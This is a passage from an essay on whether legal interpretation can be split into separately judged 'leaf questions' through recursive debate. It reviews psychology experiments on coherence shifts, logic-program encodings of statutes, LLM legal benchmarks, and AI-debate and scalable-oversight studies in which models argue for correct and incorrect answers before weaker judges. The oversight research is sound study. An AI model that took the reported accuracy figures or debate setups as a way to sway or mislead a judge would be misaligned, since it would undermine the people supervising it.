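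Similar choices affect Krishnakumar's and Mendelson's studies, because somebody had to decide which passages in an opinion count as using a canon. Both studies also rely on published opinions, and an opinion doesn't show which canons a Justice considered and left out, or whether the canons she cited changed her mind. The Supreme Court's cases are unusually difficult, and lower courts, which decide far more cases, may apply canons more regularly. Mendelson's percentages also may not describe how the present Justices use canons, because Gorsuch, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson all joined the Court after the decade she studied.

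### Do drafters' habits matter?

A textualist can accept everything the drafters said and still keep the canons, because on this view a canon describes how a reader should understand a text, whatever its writers were doing. Scalia and Garner rejected the complaint that the surplusage canon doesn't "match political reality". They said that statutes should be carefully drafted, that courts encourage sloppy work if they ignore careless additions, and that legislators who can't spot useless words should hire "eagle-eyed editors".

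This reply includes the prediction that drafters will write more carefully if judges hold them to the canons. Gluck and Bressman found some support for it. About 80% of the drafters knew by name at least one of two presumptions that protect the powers of the states, and 65% of those said that at least one played a role in their drafting. But drafters can know a canon's name without knowing its effect. Judges usually resolve doubts about whether a federal statute overrides state law in the states' favour, yet only 6% of the drafters expected this. The prediction looks even weaker for consistent usage. The drafters already wanted to use terms consistently, but the way Congress divides its work prevented them, and stricter judges can't change how Congress works.

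The textualist can also drop the prediction and defend canons solely by how readers understand statutes. Cross (2023), in *The Fair Notice Fiction*, reports that the Supreme Court now often interprets statutes only by their original public meaning. The Court argues that this lets ordinary people read statutes and so gives them notice of their obligations. Cross calls this a fiction and notes that scholars had rarely examined it. If fair notice is the reason for the canons, surveys of drafters can't refute them, because people who have to obey a law can't be expected to know which committee wrote which section.

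However, judges who take this position can't also say they apply the canons because Congress follows them. Gluck and Bressman point out that most judges describe themselves as "faithful agents" of the legislature, and that courts have mainly defended the surplusage canon as a guide to what Congress intended. That defence depends on how drafters behave, so the survey does count against it.

Alice and Bob therefore need to agree on which justification for the canons they are using before they start. If the canons describe what drafters do, Bob can answer a redundancy claim with evidence that somebody added "hospitals" to please a lobbyist. If the canons describe how readers understand a text, that evidence is irrelevant, and the leaf question becomes whether an ordinary reader who saw "medical service providers" and "hospitals" side by side would conclude that hospitals aren't medical service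 providers. A judge can check either question separately, but the answers may well differ.

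## Experiments on judging arguments about a text one at a time

A judge who knows a whole case may no longer be able to judge its parts separately, even if the parts are unrelated. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to rate the same arguments twice, first in isolation and then as part of a lawsuit. In related tests, AI researchers have shown people or language models only part of an argument about a long text and counted how often they answered correctly.

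### Ratings that follow the verdict

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 54 students to decide an invented libel case. Jack Smith, an unhappy shareholder in a struggling software company called Quest, had posted a negative message about it on an internet board for investors. The company soon went bankrupt and sued him. The two sides disagreed about six points:

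- Truth: was Smith's message well founded?
- Cause: did the message ruin the company, or did bad management?
- Motive: did Smith want revenge, or to protect other investors?
- Regulation: did he break a company rule that required him to notify the management first?
- Speech: should society regulate speech on the internet or leave it free?
- Analogy: is the internet more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't?

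Before the students heard of the case, they rated statements about each point on a scale from −5 to 5. Each statement came with its own short context about a different person or company. The students then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the points again.

Holyoak and Simon excluded six students who changed sides. The other 48 split almost evenly, with 26 deciding for Quest and 22 for Smith, but 75% chose one of the two highest levels of confidence on a five-point scale.

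The students' ratings moved apart. Before the case, those who would later decide for Quest gave its side an average rating of 0.37, and those who would decide for Smith gave it −0.20. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, so the gap had grown from about 0.6 to 3.0. Ratings on all six points moved toward each group's verdict. The change was clearest for the two analogies. Both groups mildly agreed with both at first, but afterwards students who accepted one tended to reject the other.

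This is a coherence shift, in which people's judgments of how strong separate arguments are move toward the conclusion they are reaching. The information that the case added to the isolated statements can't explain the shift by itself, because both groups of students read the same case and moved in opposite directions.

Holyoak and Simon told 30 of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and meanwhile asked which way they were leaning and how they rated the points. Their ratings had already shifted by then and hardly changed afterwards. Because stating a leaning might have committed the students to a side, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, had half of a new group rate the arguments before anyone asked for a leaning. They found coherence shifts when students were delaying their decision, and even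 when the task was only to memorise or understand the case. Telling a judge to keep an open mind until the end is therefore unlikely to keep her ratings independent.

The judge can't rely on her memory of her earlier opinions either. When Holyoak and Simon asked students to repeat their original ratings about half an hour later, the students gave ratings closer to their final view than the originals had been. In a debate, the judge's answer to each leaf question would have to be recorded before she learned the rest.

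### How far one change spreads

In a later experiment, Holyoak and Simon gave each of 64 students one of two versions of Smith's past. He had a record of constructively criticising companies he invested in in one version, and of harming and libelling them in the other. This information bears most directly on his motive. Of the students who read the unfavourable version, 78% decided for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read the favourable one.

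It also changed their opinions about whether his message was true, whether it had caused the bankruptcy, and whether he had broken the company's rule. Their ratings of the speech and analogy points moved the same way, but neither change was statistically significant on its own. The evidence for a spreading effect is therefore weakest on these two points, which are about law and policy and so matter most for legal interpretation.

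Part of the effect may also have an innocent explanation, because a man's history of libelling companies is a fair reason to doubt that his latest message was true. Holyoak and Simon tested this by comparing statistical models. Models in which Smith's past directly affected several points fitted the ratings worse than one in which it affected his motive, then the verdict, and then the other points. This result counts against the innocent explanation, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment that separated the two explanations would be.

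The students then decided a second case, about staff bonuses at an internet company, in which they again had to consider whether such a company is more like a newspaper or a telephone company. Students who had come to prefer the newspaper analogy in the libel case tended to prefer it here too. A judge who answers leaf questions in several debates might likewise carry an answer from one debate to the next, so using different judges would be safer, provided that their answers are consistent enough to combine.

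Simon, Snow and Read (2004), in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, reported five more studies, using a case with complicated facts. The pattern of shifts stayed the same when they changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. Assigning people to a verdict strongly affected how they evaluated the evidence. This is a reason to be careful with human debaters, who also argue for an assigned side and may sincerely overrate their own subclaims.

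The libel experiments used undergraduates, and judges might do better. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested US federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They gave the judges an appeal from an international tribunal and varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The facts about the defendant strongly affected the decisions, but the precedent had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendant's characteristics. Spamann and Klöhn didn't ask the judges to rate arguments before and after deciding, so they didn't test for coherence shifts, but their results suggest that legal training doesn't prevent an irrelevant fact from affecting a decision.

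### Bias or good reading?

These experiments support lawyers who distrust recursive debate. People who know the whole case don't judge its parts independently, so a judge who has read the statute and then answers twelve leaf questions hasn't made twelve separate checks. A similar effect may explain cases where a court's reasons all support the same result. Eskridge suspected that the canons in *Sweet Home*, the endangered species case, were cited for show, but the judges may also have sincerely found each canon on their own side more convincing as they approached a decision.

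A supporter of recursive debate can draw the opposite conclusion, that seeing the parts in isolation protects the judge, who can't adjust her answer to fit a verdict if she doesn't know which verdict it supports. Simon (2004) argued in *A Third View of the Black Box* that coherence shifts lead to systematic errors in trials, and that courts could introduce procedures to reduce them. Deciding each point before hearing about the others could be one such procedure.

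Which of them is right depends partly on whether the points are related. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, think that this kind of reasoning is mostly useful because it turns conflicting information into a conclusion people can act on, but that it goes wrong when inappropriate information dominates. One of their standards is that a judgment about one element should change only in response to something logically relevant. By this standard, a judge who decides that a kick scooter is play equipment may change her mind about whether it is also a vehicle, but Smith's bad character is no reason to think that the internet resembles a newspaper.

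In recursive debate, a judge who reads the earlier rounds for context also learns what is at stake, so she can't always judge a claim in isolation. In a debate about *King v. Burwell*, she would almost certainly guess from the discussion of exchanges and tax credits which answer would keep the credits. The debaters could leave out the main claim and quote only the statute, which would help in less famous cases.

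Judging arguments in isolation prevents a judge from becoming more certain than the arguments justify, but it may also leave her without an answer. Before the students read the libel case, 85% of them had an average rating between −1 and 1, which is close to neutral. Of their ten isolated ratings, only the one on whether the law ought to regulate communication over the internet predicted their verdict. Adding up each student's isolated ratings to decide the case would have produced many near-ties, which a small error in one rating could have reversed. Nobody knows the correct verdict, so we can't say which set of ratings was more accurate.

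### Text against purpose

The libel case mixed questions of fact, law and policy, and none of its six points was mainly about the meaning of a text. The closest was about whether Smith had complied with the company's rule.

Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida tested more directly how people read rules in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020). They asked people whether someone had broken a rule, and varied whether the person's behaviour went against the rule's text, its purpose, both or neither. For example, an ambulance that enters the park to treat an injured child goes against the text of "No vehicles in the park" but not against the aim of keeping people safe. Both text and purpose affected the answers, and text had the stronger effect overall. People gave more weight to purpose when they answered spontaneously, and kept more closely to the text in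 conditions that encouraged careful analysis.

Hannikainen and colleagues later ran a study in 15 countries, *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022). People generally relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, though the extent varied widely between countries. Legal experts relied on the letter more than laypeople did, and were less influenced by whether they thought the behaviour was morally wrong.

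These results are a problem for debaters who want to leave the weighing of text and purpose to the judge. In the ambulance example, it is fairly clear what the text covers and what the purpose requires, so Alice and Bob would agree on both leaf questions. They would disagree about whether text or purpose should prevail, and the judge's answer may depend on how long she has to think and whether she is a lawyer. Recursive debate gives her a narrow question and time to consider it. If this has the same effect as the analytic conditions in the experiment, recursive debate would favour the text even though nobody chose that result.

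### Checking film reviews one step at a time

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested something much closer to recursive debate in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review saw only one step each. Some estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations.

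Ought accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid. Forty-nine trees had enough judgments for analysis. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. The method classified 65% of the claims correctly with one layer of quotations and 69% with subclaims as well. This difference was small, so two layers may not have been better than one.

Even 69% is a generous estimate, because Ought saw the data before choosing how to combine different judges' estimates for a step and how high the result had to be. Other reasonable settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. At the best settings, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

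Ought also examined individual mistakes, and several have close parallels in law. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, which called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", made the claim look plausible. Anyone who read the review would have known that the activists were immature adults, since one was a college graduate. But the evidence was spread over the review, and the second expert couldn't find a short quotation that showed they were adults. Bob's task is easier with clause 31 of the by-law, because one sentence mentions bicycles. He would face the expert's problem if Alice quoted a few phrases that gave a false idea of a whole statute.

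In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that he was glad about the politics. In fact, he admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the gap. The second expert could have pointed it out in one sentence, but the rules allowed only quotations. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed under the settings Ought used for this analysis. Recursive debate should do better here, because Bob can say in his own words that the subclaims don't support the conclusion.

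The true claims that failed are a harder problem. One paragraph in a review described one person after another being rude to the film's main character. No single sentence praised the film, but the paragraph as a whole suggested that it was good. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, and they might. But the same difficulty would arise for a lawyer who thinks a statute has an overall character that no single clause expresses.

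### Debates about long stories

Most later experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had writers argue for a correct answer and an incorrect one, each with short passages from the story as evidence. The writers earned a bonus for every judge who chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, far too little time to read it. The passages made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments gave no further improvement, and the judges did best with the passages alone.

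The arguments in that study didn't respond to each other, which might be why they didn't help. The team then added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), but judges performed about equally well with and without the debate.

Researchers got better results when the judge couldn't open the story at all. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate over several rounds and quote from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after a conversation with a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60%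 without one, and weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% and 48% of the time.

These results contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to, because each study compared debate with something different. Parrish's team compared it with a brief look at the story, Michael and colleagues with a one-sided adviser, and Khan and colleagues with no information about the story beyond the question. A judge who knows nothing about the story can learn a lot from the quotations alone. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, reports a similar pattern with language models as judges. Debate was better than a one-sided adviser on every kind of task, but it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't.

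*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a comparison that bears directly on judging arguments one at a time. The judge, again a language model, either read a debate or read arguments from advisers who didn't respond to each other. These figures show how often it chose the right answer:

| What the judge read | Easy questions | Hard questions |
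|---|---|---|
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Both advisers' arguments together | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Each adviser's arguments separately, with the two judgments averaged | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| One adviser's arguments only | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Most of the improvement came from hearing both sides, and replies added at most a few points. The judge also did about three points better when it considered the two sides together than when it judged them separately, a small difference that someone who believes in reading things as a whole would predict. A second round of debate made no difference to accuracy. These experiments don't test recursion, because the debaters never split the original question into smaller ones.

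The language models in these studies are now two or more years old. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps judges who are weaker than the systems they supervise, which is the situation recursive debate is meant for.

### Stories have answers that statutes may lack

All the experiments on stories and reviews had an answer key. The researchers needed one to measure accuracy, but it limits how far the results apply to law.

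Someone who has time to read a whole story will usually know the answer to a question about it. The judge hasn't read the story, so the debaters can help her by quoting the right passage. In difficult legal disputes, however, reading the whole text doesn't produce an agreed answer. The Justices in *King v. Burwell* could all read the whole Affordable Care Act, and they still disagreed.

Ought's design shows how researchers can unintentionally exclude this kind of dispute. Its experts had to make claims they considered at least 90% likely to be true or false, because otherwise nobody could have said whether the judges were right. Even so, Ought found that the truth of five of the twelve rejected true claims was ambiguous. Such a rule would exclude most disputes that reach a supreme court.

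The experiments are therefore good evidence about context dependence. They suggest that exact quotations can make up for much of what the judge hasn't read, though not always when the answer depends on an impression spread across the whole text. They are poor evidence about weighing, because a question with a clear answer rarely requires the judge to decide how much a law's purpose should count against its wording.

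Researchers could still check whether several debates about the same clause reach the same result, or whether a judge's answer to a leaf question matches the answers of lawyers who have read the whole statute. Consistent results could be wrong, but if the results changed with the order of the arguments or the choice of judge, that would be a good reason not to trust them.

### Debating the Japanese Civil Code

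Legal questions can also have an answer key if they come from an exam rather than an appeal. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used 264 yes-or-no questions about the Japanese Civil Code. Each question came with the relevant article or articles, and the language models had to decide whether a statement followed from them. Three copies of a model, each playing a different kind of expert, discussed the question and then either tried to reach agreement or voted.

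The table compares the average accuracy of these groups with the best result for a single model:

| Model | Working alone | Seeking agreement | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.5% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

Discussion helped two of the models, slightly hurt the strongest and clearly hurt the weakest. The experiment didn't test recursive debate, because the agents cooperated, nobody had to defend a false answer, and there was no separate judge. All four models are also small compared with the leading systems of 2026. But Nguyen and colleagues' examples show what happens when several readers divide up a legal text.

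In some of the successes, the group of agents used context that a single model missed. Under Article 102, nobody can cancel an agent's act on the ground that the agent lacked full legal capacity, unless the agent was acting as legal agent for another person of restricted capacity. A model working alone got the question wrong in all three attempts, apparently because it applied only the main rule. In the group, the first agent noticed the exception and the others agreed. Another question required two articles, one making co-owners share management costs and one letting a co-owner claim against whoever acquires another's share. The group combined them, while the single model used only the first. In both examples, quoting one more sentence could settle the disputed point.

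Longer discussions tended to make the answers worse. In one example, the agents judged the statement that a creditor who holds land as security bears its management costs "unless the contract provides otherwise". All three correctly accepted it at first. Then one objected that Article 357, which makes the creditor pay, contains no such exception, and the other two changed their answers. Nguyen and colleagues call the objection spurious, but it was accurate about the wording of Article 357. The exception is in Article 359 of the same Code, which lets the parties agree otherwise. Quoting that article would have settled the argument, and without it the agents had good reason to accept the objection. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the groups kept failing on 17 to 24% of the questions, mostly because the answer required legal knowledge that the supplied text didn't state.

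More context may not be enough when the answer key depends on an interpretation. Article 136 lets a person waive the benefit of a deadline, "provided, however, that the waiver may not harm the other party". The agents had to decide whether this bars a waiver that would harm the other party. All three said yes, but the official answer is no. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the article limits the waiver's effect, not the waiver itself. That reading is sensible, but an ordinary reader could easily agree with the agents, and the quoted sentence alone doesn't show that they were wrong.

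Disagreement among the agents was a useful warning that an answer might be wrong. For the middling models, the answers were right about 70% of the time when the vote was unanimous and 48% when it was split, which is no better than guessing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sending the questions with split votes to a human expert. That would help with questions that are difficult for the agents, but it wouldn't have caught the mistake about Article 136, where all the agents gave the same answer from the start.

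## Statutes written as programs and language models tested on statutes

A computer program can apply a statute only after someone has split it into explicit rules. Programmers have done this since at least the 1980s, so their work tests part of what recursive debate assumes. Their programs define exactly how the rules combine, and a person can check each line separately. More recently, researchers have tested whether language models can split a statute themselves, apply the resulting rules, or decide what disputed words mean. Both programs and models have done much better at applying rules whose meaning is settled than at choosing between readings.

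### The British Nationality Act as a logic program

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language in which each rule has the form "this conclusion holds if these conditions hold". Under the Act's first rule, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, her father or mother was a British citizen or was settled in the country. To check whether somebody is a citizen, the computer starts from that conclusion and works down through the conditions until it reaches facts that a user can supply, such as a place of birth. The questions about these facts are much like leaf questions, except that the computer goes through every branch it needs rather than just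 one.

The programmers couldn't translate each section of the Act on its own. Later sections depend on when a person became a citizen and under which section, because the Act treats citizens "by descent" differently when their own children are born abroad. The programmers therefore had to add a date and a section number to the first rule. This context dependence caused little trouble, because once the rule had both, anyone could compare it with the first section of the Act and see whether it was right.

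Some phrases were harder to program. The Act requires certain applicants to be of "good character" or to have "sufficient knowledge" of English, and the program's user had to answer such questions. The Act also provides that a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as the child of qualifying parents "unless the contrary is shown". The programmers treated the contrary as not shown whenever the computer couldn't derive it from the information it had. In choosing this sensible reading, they also made a decision about how hard an official has to look for the parents.

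### A tax rule in Catala

Catala is a newer programming language for statutes, which the French researchers Denis Merigoux and Nicolas Chataing presented with Jonathan Protzenko in 2021. The programmer places the code for each paragraph directly below the paragraph itself, so that a lawyer can compare the two. Statutes often give a general rule first and its exceptions later, and Catala code can keep that order. One of its inventors' examples was section 121 of the US tax code, which lets people who sell their home leave some of the profit out of their taxable income. In plain pseudo-code, the limit on that amount looks roughly like this:

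```
RULE
  The limit is $250,000.

EXCEPTION
  The limit is $500,000
    IF a married couple files a joint tax return
    AND at least one of them owned the home
        for two of the last five years
    AND both of them used it as their principal
        residence for two of the last five years
    AND neither of them used this tax break
        for another sale in the last two years.
```

The exception applies only if all its conditions are true, so Bob could go straight to a false one if he knew the couple's history. In Catala, if two exceptions apply at once and nobody has specified which has priority, the program stops with an error. The programmer then knows that the combining rule is incomplete and has to go back to a lawyer.

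Most of the difficulty is in the words "principal residence". Suppose a woman spends seven months of the year in a flat near her office and five in a country house where her family lives. Under US tax regulations, the home where she spends most of the year is ordinarily her principal residence, but officials also consider where she works, where her family lives, which address she puts on her tax return and several other factors. The regulations don't specify how much weight each factor gets, so somebody has to weigh them to give the program the yes or no it needs.

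### Where the interpretation happened

Even a single "and" can require interpretation. Janeček and Sartor take the example "Individuals with a degree in law and in computing may apply" from Layman Allen and Charles Saxon's work on ambiguous grammar in legal texts. Applicants might need both degrees, or either one might be enough. A programmer has to write AND or OR. The program will run with either, but the choice settles who is eligible before anyone applies.

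The programmer also can't leave the dispute unresolved in the program. Janeček and Sartor explain that a consistent set of rules can contain a vague term, but not two incompatible interpretations of it. If Alice and Bob disagree about the two degrees, each can write a correct program for their own reading, and a judge can't determine which reading is right by running both programs.

These programs show that once people have chosen a reading of a statute, they can split it into separately checkable steps. That is still good evidence against the strongest forms of holism, because Sergot and his colleagues could hardly have translated the Nationality Act rule by rule if nobody could understand any section without settling the meaning of all the others. But programmers tend to pick statutes about nationality, tax and benefits, which are full of definitions, dates and amounts. They would probably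 have much less success with a constitutional guarantee of free speech.

### Arguments that attack each other

Other researchers wanted to represent the dispute itself, so they dropped the requirement that a system's rules be consistent. In the models that Janeček and Sartor describe, each canon becomes a rule that holds unless there is a stronger reason against it. For example, if including bicycles fits the ordinary use of "vehicle", then "vehicle" should include bicycles. A graph shows which arguments support or attack which others. Each argument is labeled IN if no IN argument attacks it, and OUT otherwise.

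A judge can settle a good deal with these labels without using weights. Suppose the park officer supports her claim about ordinary usage with a survey, and Tom, the boy with the small bicycle, objects that the survey asked only about adults' bicycles. If nobody answers his objection, it is IN, and the officer's evidence is OUT, along with any conclusion that depends on it. If she then produces a page of the survey about children's bicycles, and Tom has no reply, his objection is OUT and her argument is IN again. The judge can follow each step without deciding how much ordinary usage matters. The graph also makes unanswered arguments easy to find. In a graph of *King v. Burwell*, Scalia's point about the territories would have no reply from Roberts.

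The labels are much less useful when two arguments attack each other directly, as the officer's argument from ordinary usage and Tom's argument from purpose do. Labeling hers IN and his OUT is consistent, but so is the reverse. A cautious rule would accept neither argument, and the kick scooter problem recurs.

Janeček and Sartor avoid this by ranking Tom's argument higher, since in their model a weaker argument can't successfully attack a stronger one. But if Tom defends that ranking by arguing that purpose usually prevails, the officer can answer that ordinary usage usually does, and these two arguments attack each other in the same way. A fixed ranking would end the exchange, but courts don't have one. Even if they did, a judge could use it only to decide which of two arguments wins, not whether three weaker ones together outweigh a strong one.

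### Language models and the tax code

Language models can now do some of the programmer's work, and researchers have often tested them on tax law. In 2020 Nils Holzenberger and colleagues translated several sections of the US tax code into Prolog and made up a few hundred short cases. The Prolog program solved every case, while the language models of the time did little better than chance at deciding whether a section applied.

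Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme responded in 2021 by dividing the task into four:

1. Find the phrases in a section that stand for something in a case, such as "the taxpayer" or "the taxable year".
2. Work out which of these phrases refer to the same thing.
3. Work out how the conditions fit together and which other sections they rely on.
4. Fill in the details of a particular case.

Models did better with this added structure, and the researchers could see which step had gone wrong. This is some support for splitting legal questions, but the structure came from a Prolog program whose authors had already decided what each section meant.

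*On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) gave that job to language models too. First, several copies of a model read the tax sections, listed the legal concepts, wrote out the rules and turned them into a program. Then a model translated the facts of a case into those concepts, and ordinary software drew the conclusions and calculated the tax. In one case, Alice's husband had died in 2017 and she kept a home for their son in 2019. The model recorded these facts, the software inferred that she was a "surviving spouse", and the program applied the more favourable tax rates for married couples.

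They tried the second stage on 96 cases and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the right amount. The table gives average accuracy for ordinary models and for two "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer:

| Method | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly from the statute | 18.8% | 87.0% |
| Writing new code for each case | 58.3% | 95.4% |
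| Applying the rules from the first stage | 76.4% | 82.3% |

Splitting the task helped the ordinary models a great deal. Two of them couldn't complete the last method, but leaving them out of the other averages hardly changes the comparison. Both reasoning models, however, did worse with the extracted rules than when they answered directly from the statute.

Some of the errors suggest why. The first stage had produced no term for itemised deductions, which are particular expenses taxpayers can subtract from their income. In one case Alice earned $33,408 and could deduct four such amounts, but the system ignored all four and overstated her tax. A model that reads the whole statute can still notice the deductions, but a model given only the extracted rules can't account for them. In debate theory's terms, the split was invalid because correct answers to all the smaller questions didn't produce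 the correct tax, and Bob could have pointed this out by quoting one line of the statute.

Other errors involved priority. A widow with a child may seem to qualify both as a surviving spouse and as a "head of household", and the program sometimes applied the wrong status. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, explain why such choices can be difficult. Lawyers generally apply a special law, such as a consumer protection act, before a general one about sales. This is simple when the choice depends on one fact, such as whether the buyer is a consumer. But legislators often save space by having the special law refer back to parts of the general one, sometimes only "where applicable", so someone has to decide which parts apply. Linna and Linna conclude that current techniques can help with narrow tasks but not with those that require discretion. They based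 this on an analysis of what judges have to do and didn't test any systems.

In the first stage of Sadowski and Chudziak's system, a model read a statute and wrote down its meaning as rules. The system tested these rules on practice cases with known answers and revised them until it got every practice case right. This resembles interpretation, but it relies on correct answers that nobody has for a disputed clause. Newer models would probably do better on all 96 cases, but they would have the same difficulty with a dispute like *King v. Burwell*.

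### Recognising an interpretive argument

Before a debater can split a court's reasoning, it has to recognise which sentences are reasons and what they support. Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, tested four language models on this, using 28 decisions of the German Constitutional Court. German lawyers traditionally distinguish four kinds of interpretive argument: from wording, from the system of provisions around the disputed one, from the lawmakers' intentions, and from the objective purpose of the rule. The models had to say whether a given sentence used each kind and answer three related yes-or-no questions.

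Ringe scored them with F1, a measure that falls both when a model picks out wrong sentences and when it misses right ones. If P is the share of the model's picks that are correct and R is the share of the correct sentences that it picks, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R), here multiplied by 100. Each model worked with two sets of instructions, one that an expert had written and one that software had tried to improve. Across these eight combinations, the average score on the seven questions ran from 70.4 to 79.2. The kinds of argument differed much more than the models did:

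| Kind of argument | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Wording | 82.9 |
| Purpose | 70.9 |
| Lawmakers' intentions | 70.2 |
| System of provisions | 58.4 |

The last kind, which was the hardest in six of the eight combinations, is the closest to what lawyers mean by reading a text as a whole. One of Ringe's examples shows how easily a reader can misjudge it. In one sentence, the Court discussed whether the "electoral act" mentioned in section 37 of the electoral law ends on the evening of the main election. In the next, it noted that section 46 takes away a member's seat if officials make a "redetermination" of the election result. The Court was using section 46 as evidence about section 37, so the argument was about the system of provisions. But the quotation marks around "redetermination" make the second sentence look like an argument about the wording of section 46.

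A judge can still answer this question separately, because she needs to know which reading the sentence supports but not whether that reading is right. Ringe therefore gave the models both sentences and some surrounding text. The models still tended to treat any mention of a second provision as a systematic argument, and to miss systematic arguments that didn't mention one.

A debater normally labels its own arguments, so these mistakes may matter less than the results on another question, whether a sentence supports the reading at all. The models scored from 64.4 to 79.4 on that question and often accepted a restatement or consequence of the reading as a reason for it. If a judge made the same mistake, Alice could support her claim that clause 2 bans bicycles by saying that cyclists must therefore leave them at the gate.

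The benchmark is small. The test for each kind of argument had 120 pairs of sentences, only 30 of them positive examples, and one doctoral student in law chose all the correct answers. Ringe also notes that it is unclear how well the most capable commercial models would do. Above all, a model can recognise that the Court argued from section 46 without being able to judge whether the argument was good.

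### Different readers of the same rule

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether several models interpret the same rule the same way. Instead of statutes, it used 56 rules for AI systems, adapted from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Five other models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, at least one disagreed in more than 85% of them.

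Next, they gave the models instructions based on legal interpretation. Two of the twelve instructions asked for a narrow reading, like a textualist's, or a broad one, like a purposivist's, and the other ten came from individual canons. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the judges agree and highest when they split evenly:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y), where P(y) is the share of judges who give answer y.

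On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, the models disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no instruction about how to interpret. Agreement improved on some rules under many different instructions and on others under only a few. A shared method can therefore make answers more consistent, but this doesn't show that the method is right, so agreement among five textualists about *Bostock* gives a purposivist no reason to accept their reading.

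Without instructions, all five models tended to give broad readings, though they gave narrower ones for a few rules. The legal experts in Hannikainen and colleagues' study tended instead to follow a rule's letter. The two studies used very different rules, so the comparison is only suggestive. But anyone who replaces a human judge with a language model should check whether its readings tend towards text or purpose, because the choice of model could decide a debate between the two.

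He and colleagues also had a model redraft the rules that caused the most disagreement among the twelve ways of reading. One original rule was "Your response must discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty, and inhuman or degrading treatment". In the new version, a response must not "promote or condone" these things, and average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, though a neutral account of medieval torture satisfies the new version but arguably not the original. He and colleagues acknowledge that redrafting can shift the meaning and that more consistent readings may not match what the rule's author intended.

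Alice and Bob can't redraft a statute, but they can redraft a leaf question, which carries the same risk. Judges will disagree more about "Is a bicycle a vehicle?" than about "Does a bicycle have wheels and carry a person?" The second question is useful only if its answer settles the first, and whether it does is the point in dispute.

### Asking a language model what words mean

Some judges and scholars have asked language models directly what disputed words mean. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman used language models to interpret contracts, a method they call generative interpretation.

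Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), object that the method has two gaps. The first is reliability, since small changes unrelated to meaning can reverse the answer. The second is epistemic, since nobody has shown that even stable answers would measure what a text means.

Their main example of unreliability is a marriage contract that Arbel and Hoffman had studied. The wife's payment depended on the length of the marriage, which the contract measured up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. She had filed once, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later, so millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman asked an OpenAI model and looked at the probability it gave each possible next word. "Second" was more than a hundred times as likely as "first". Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the test with a later version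 of the model and found that "first" was more than twice as likely as "second".

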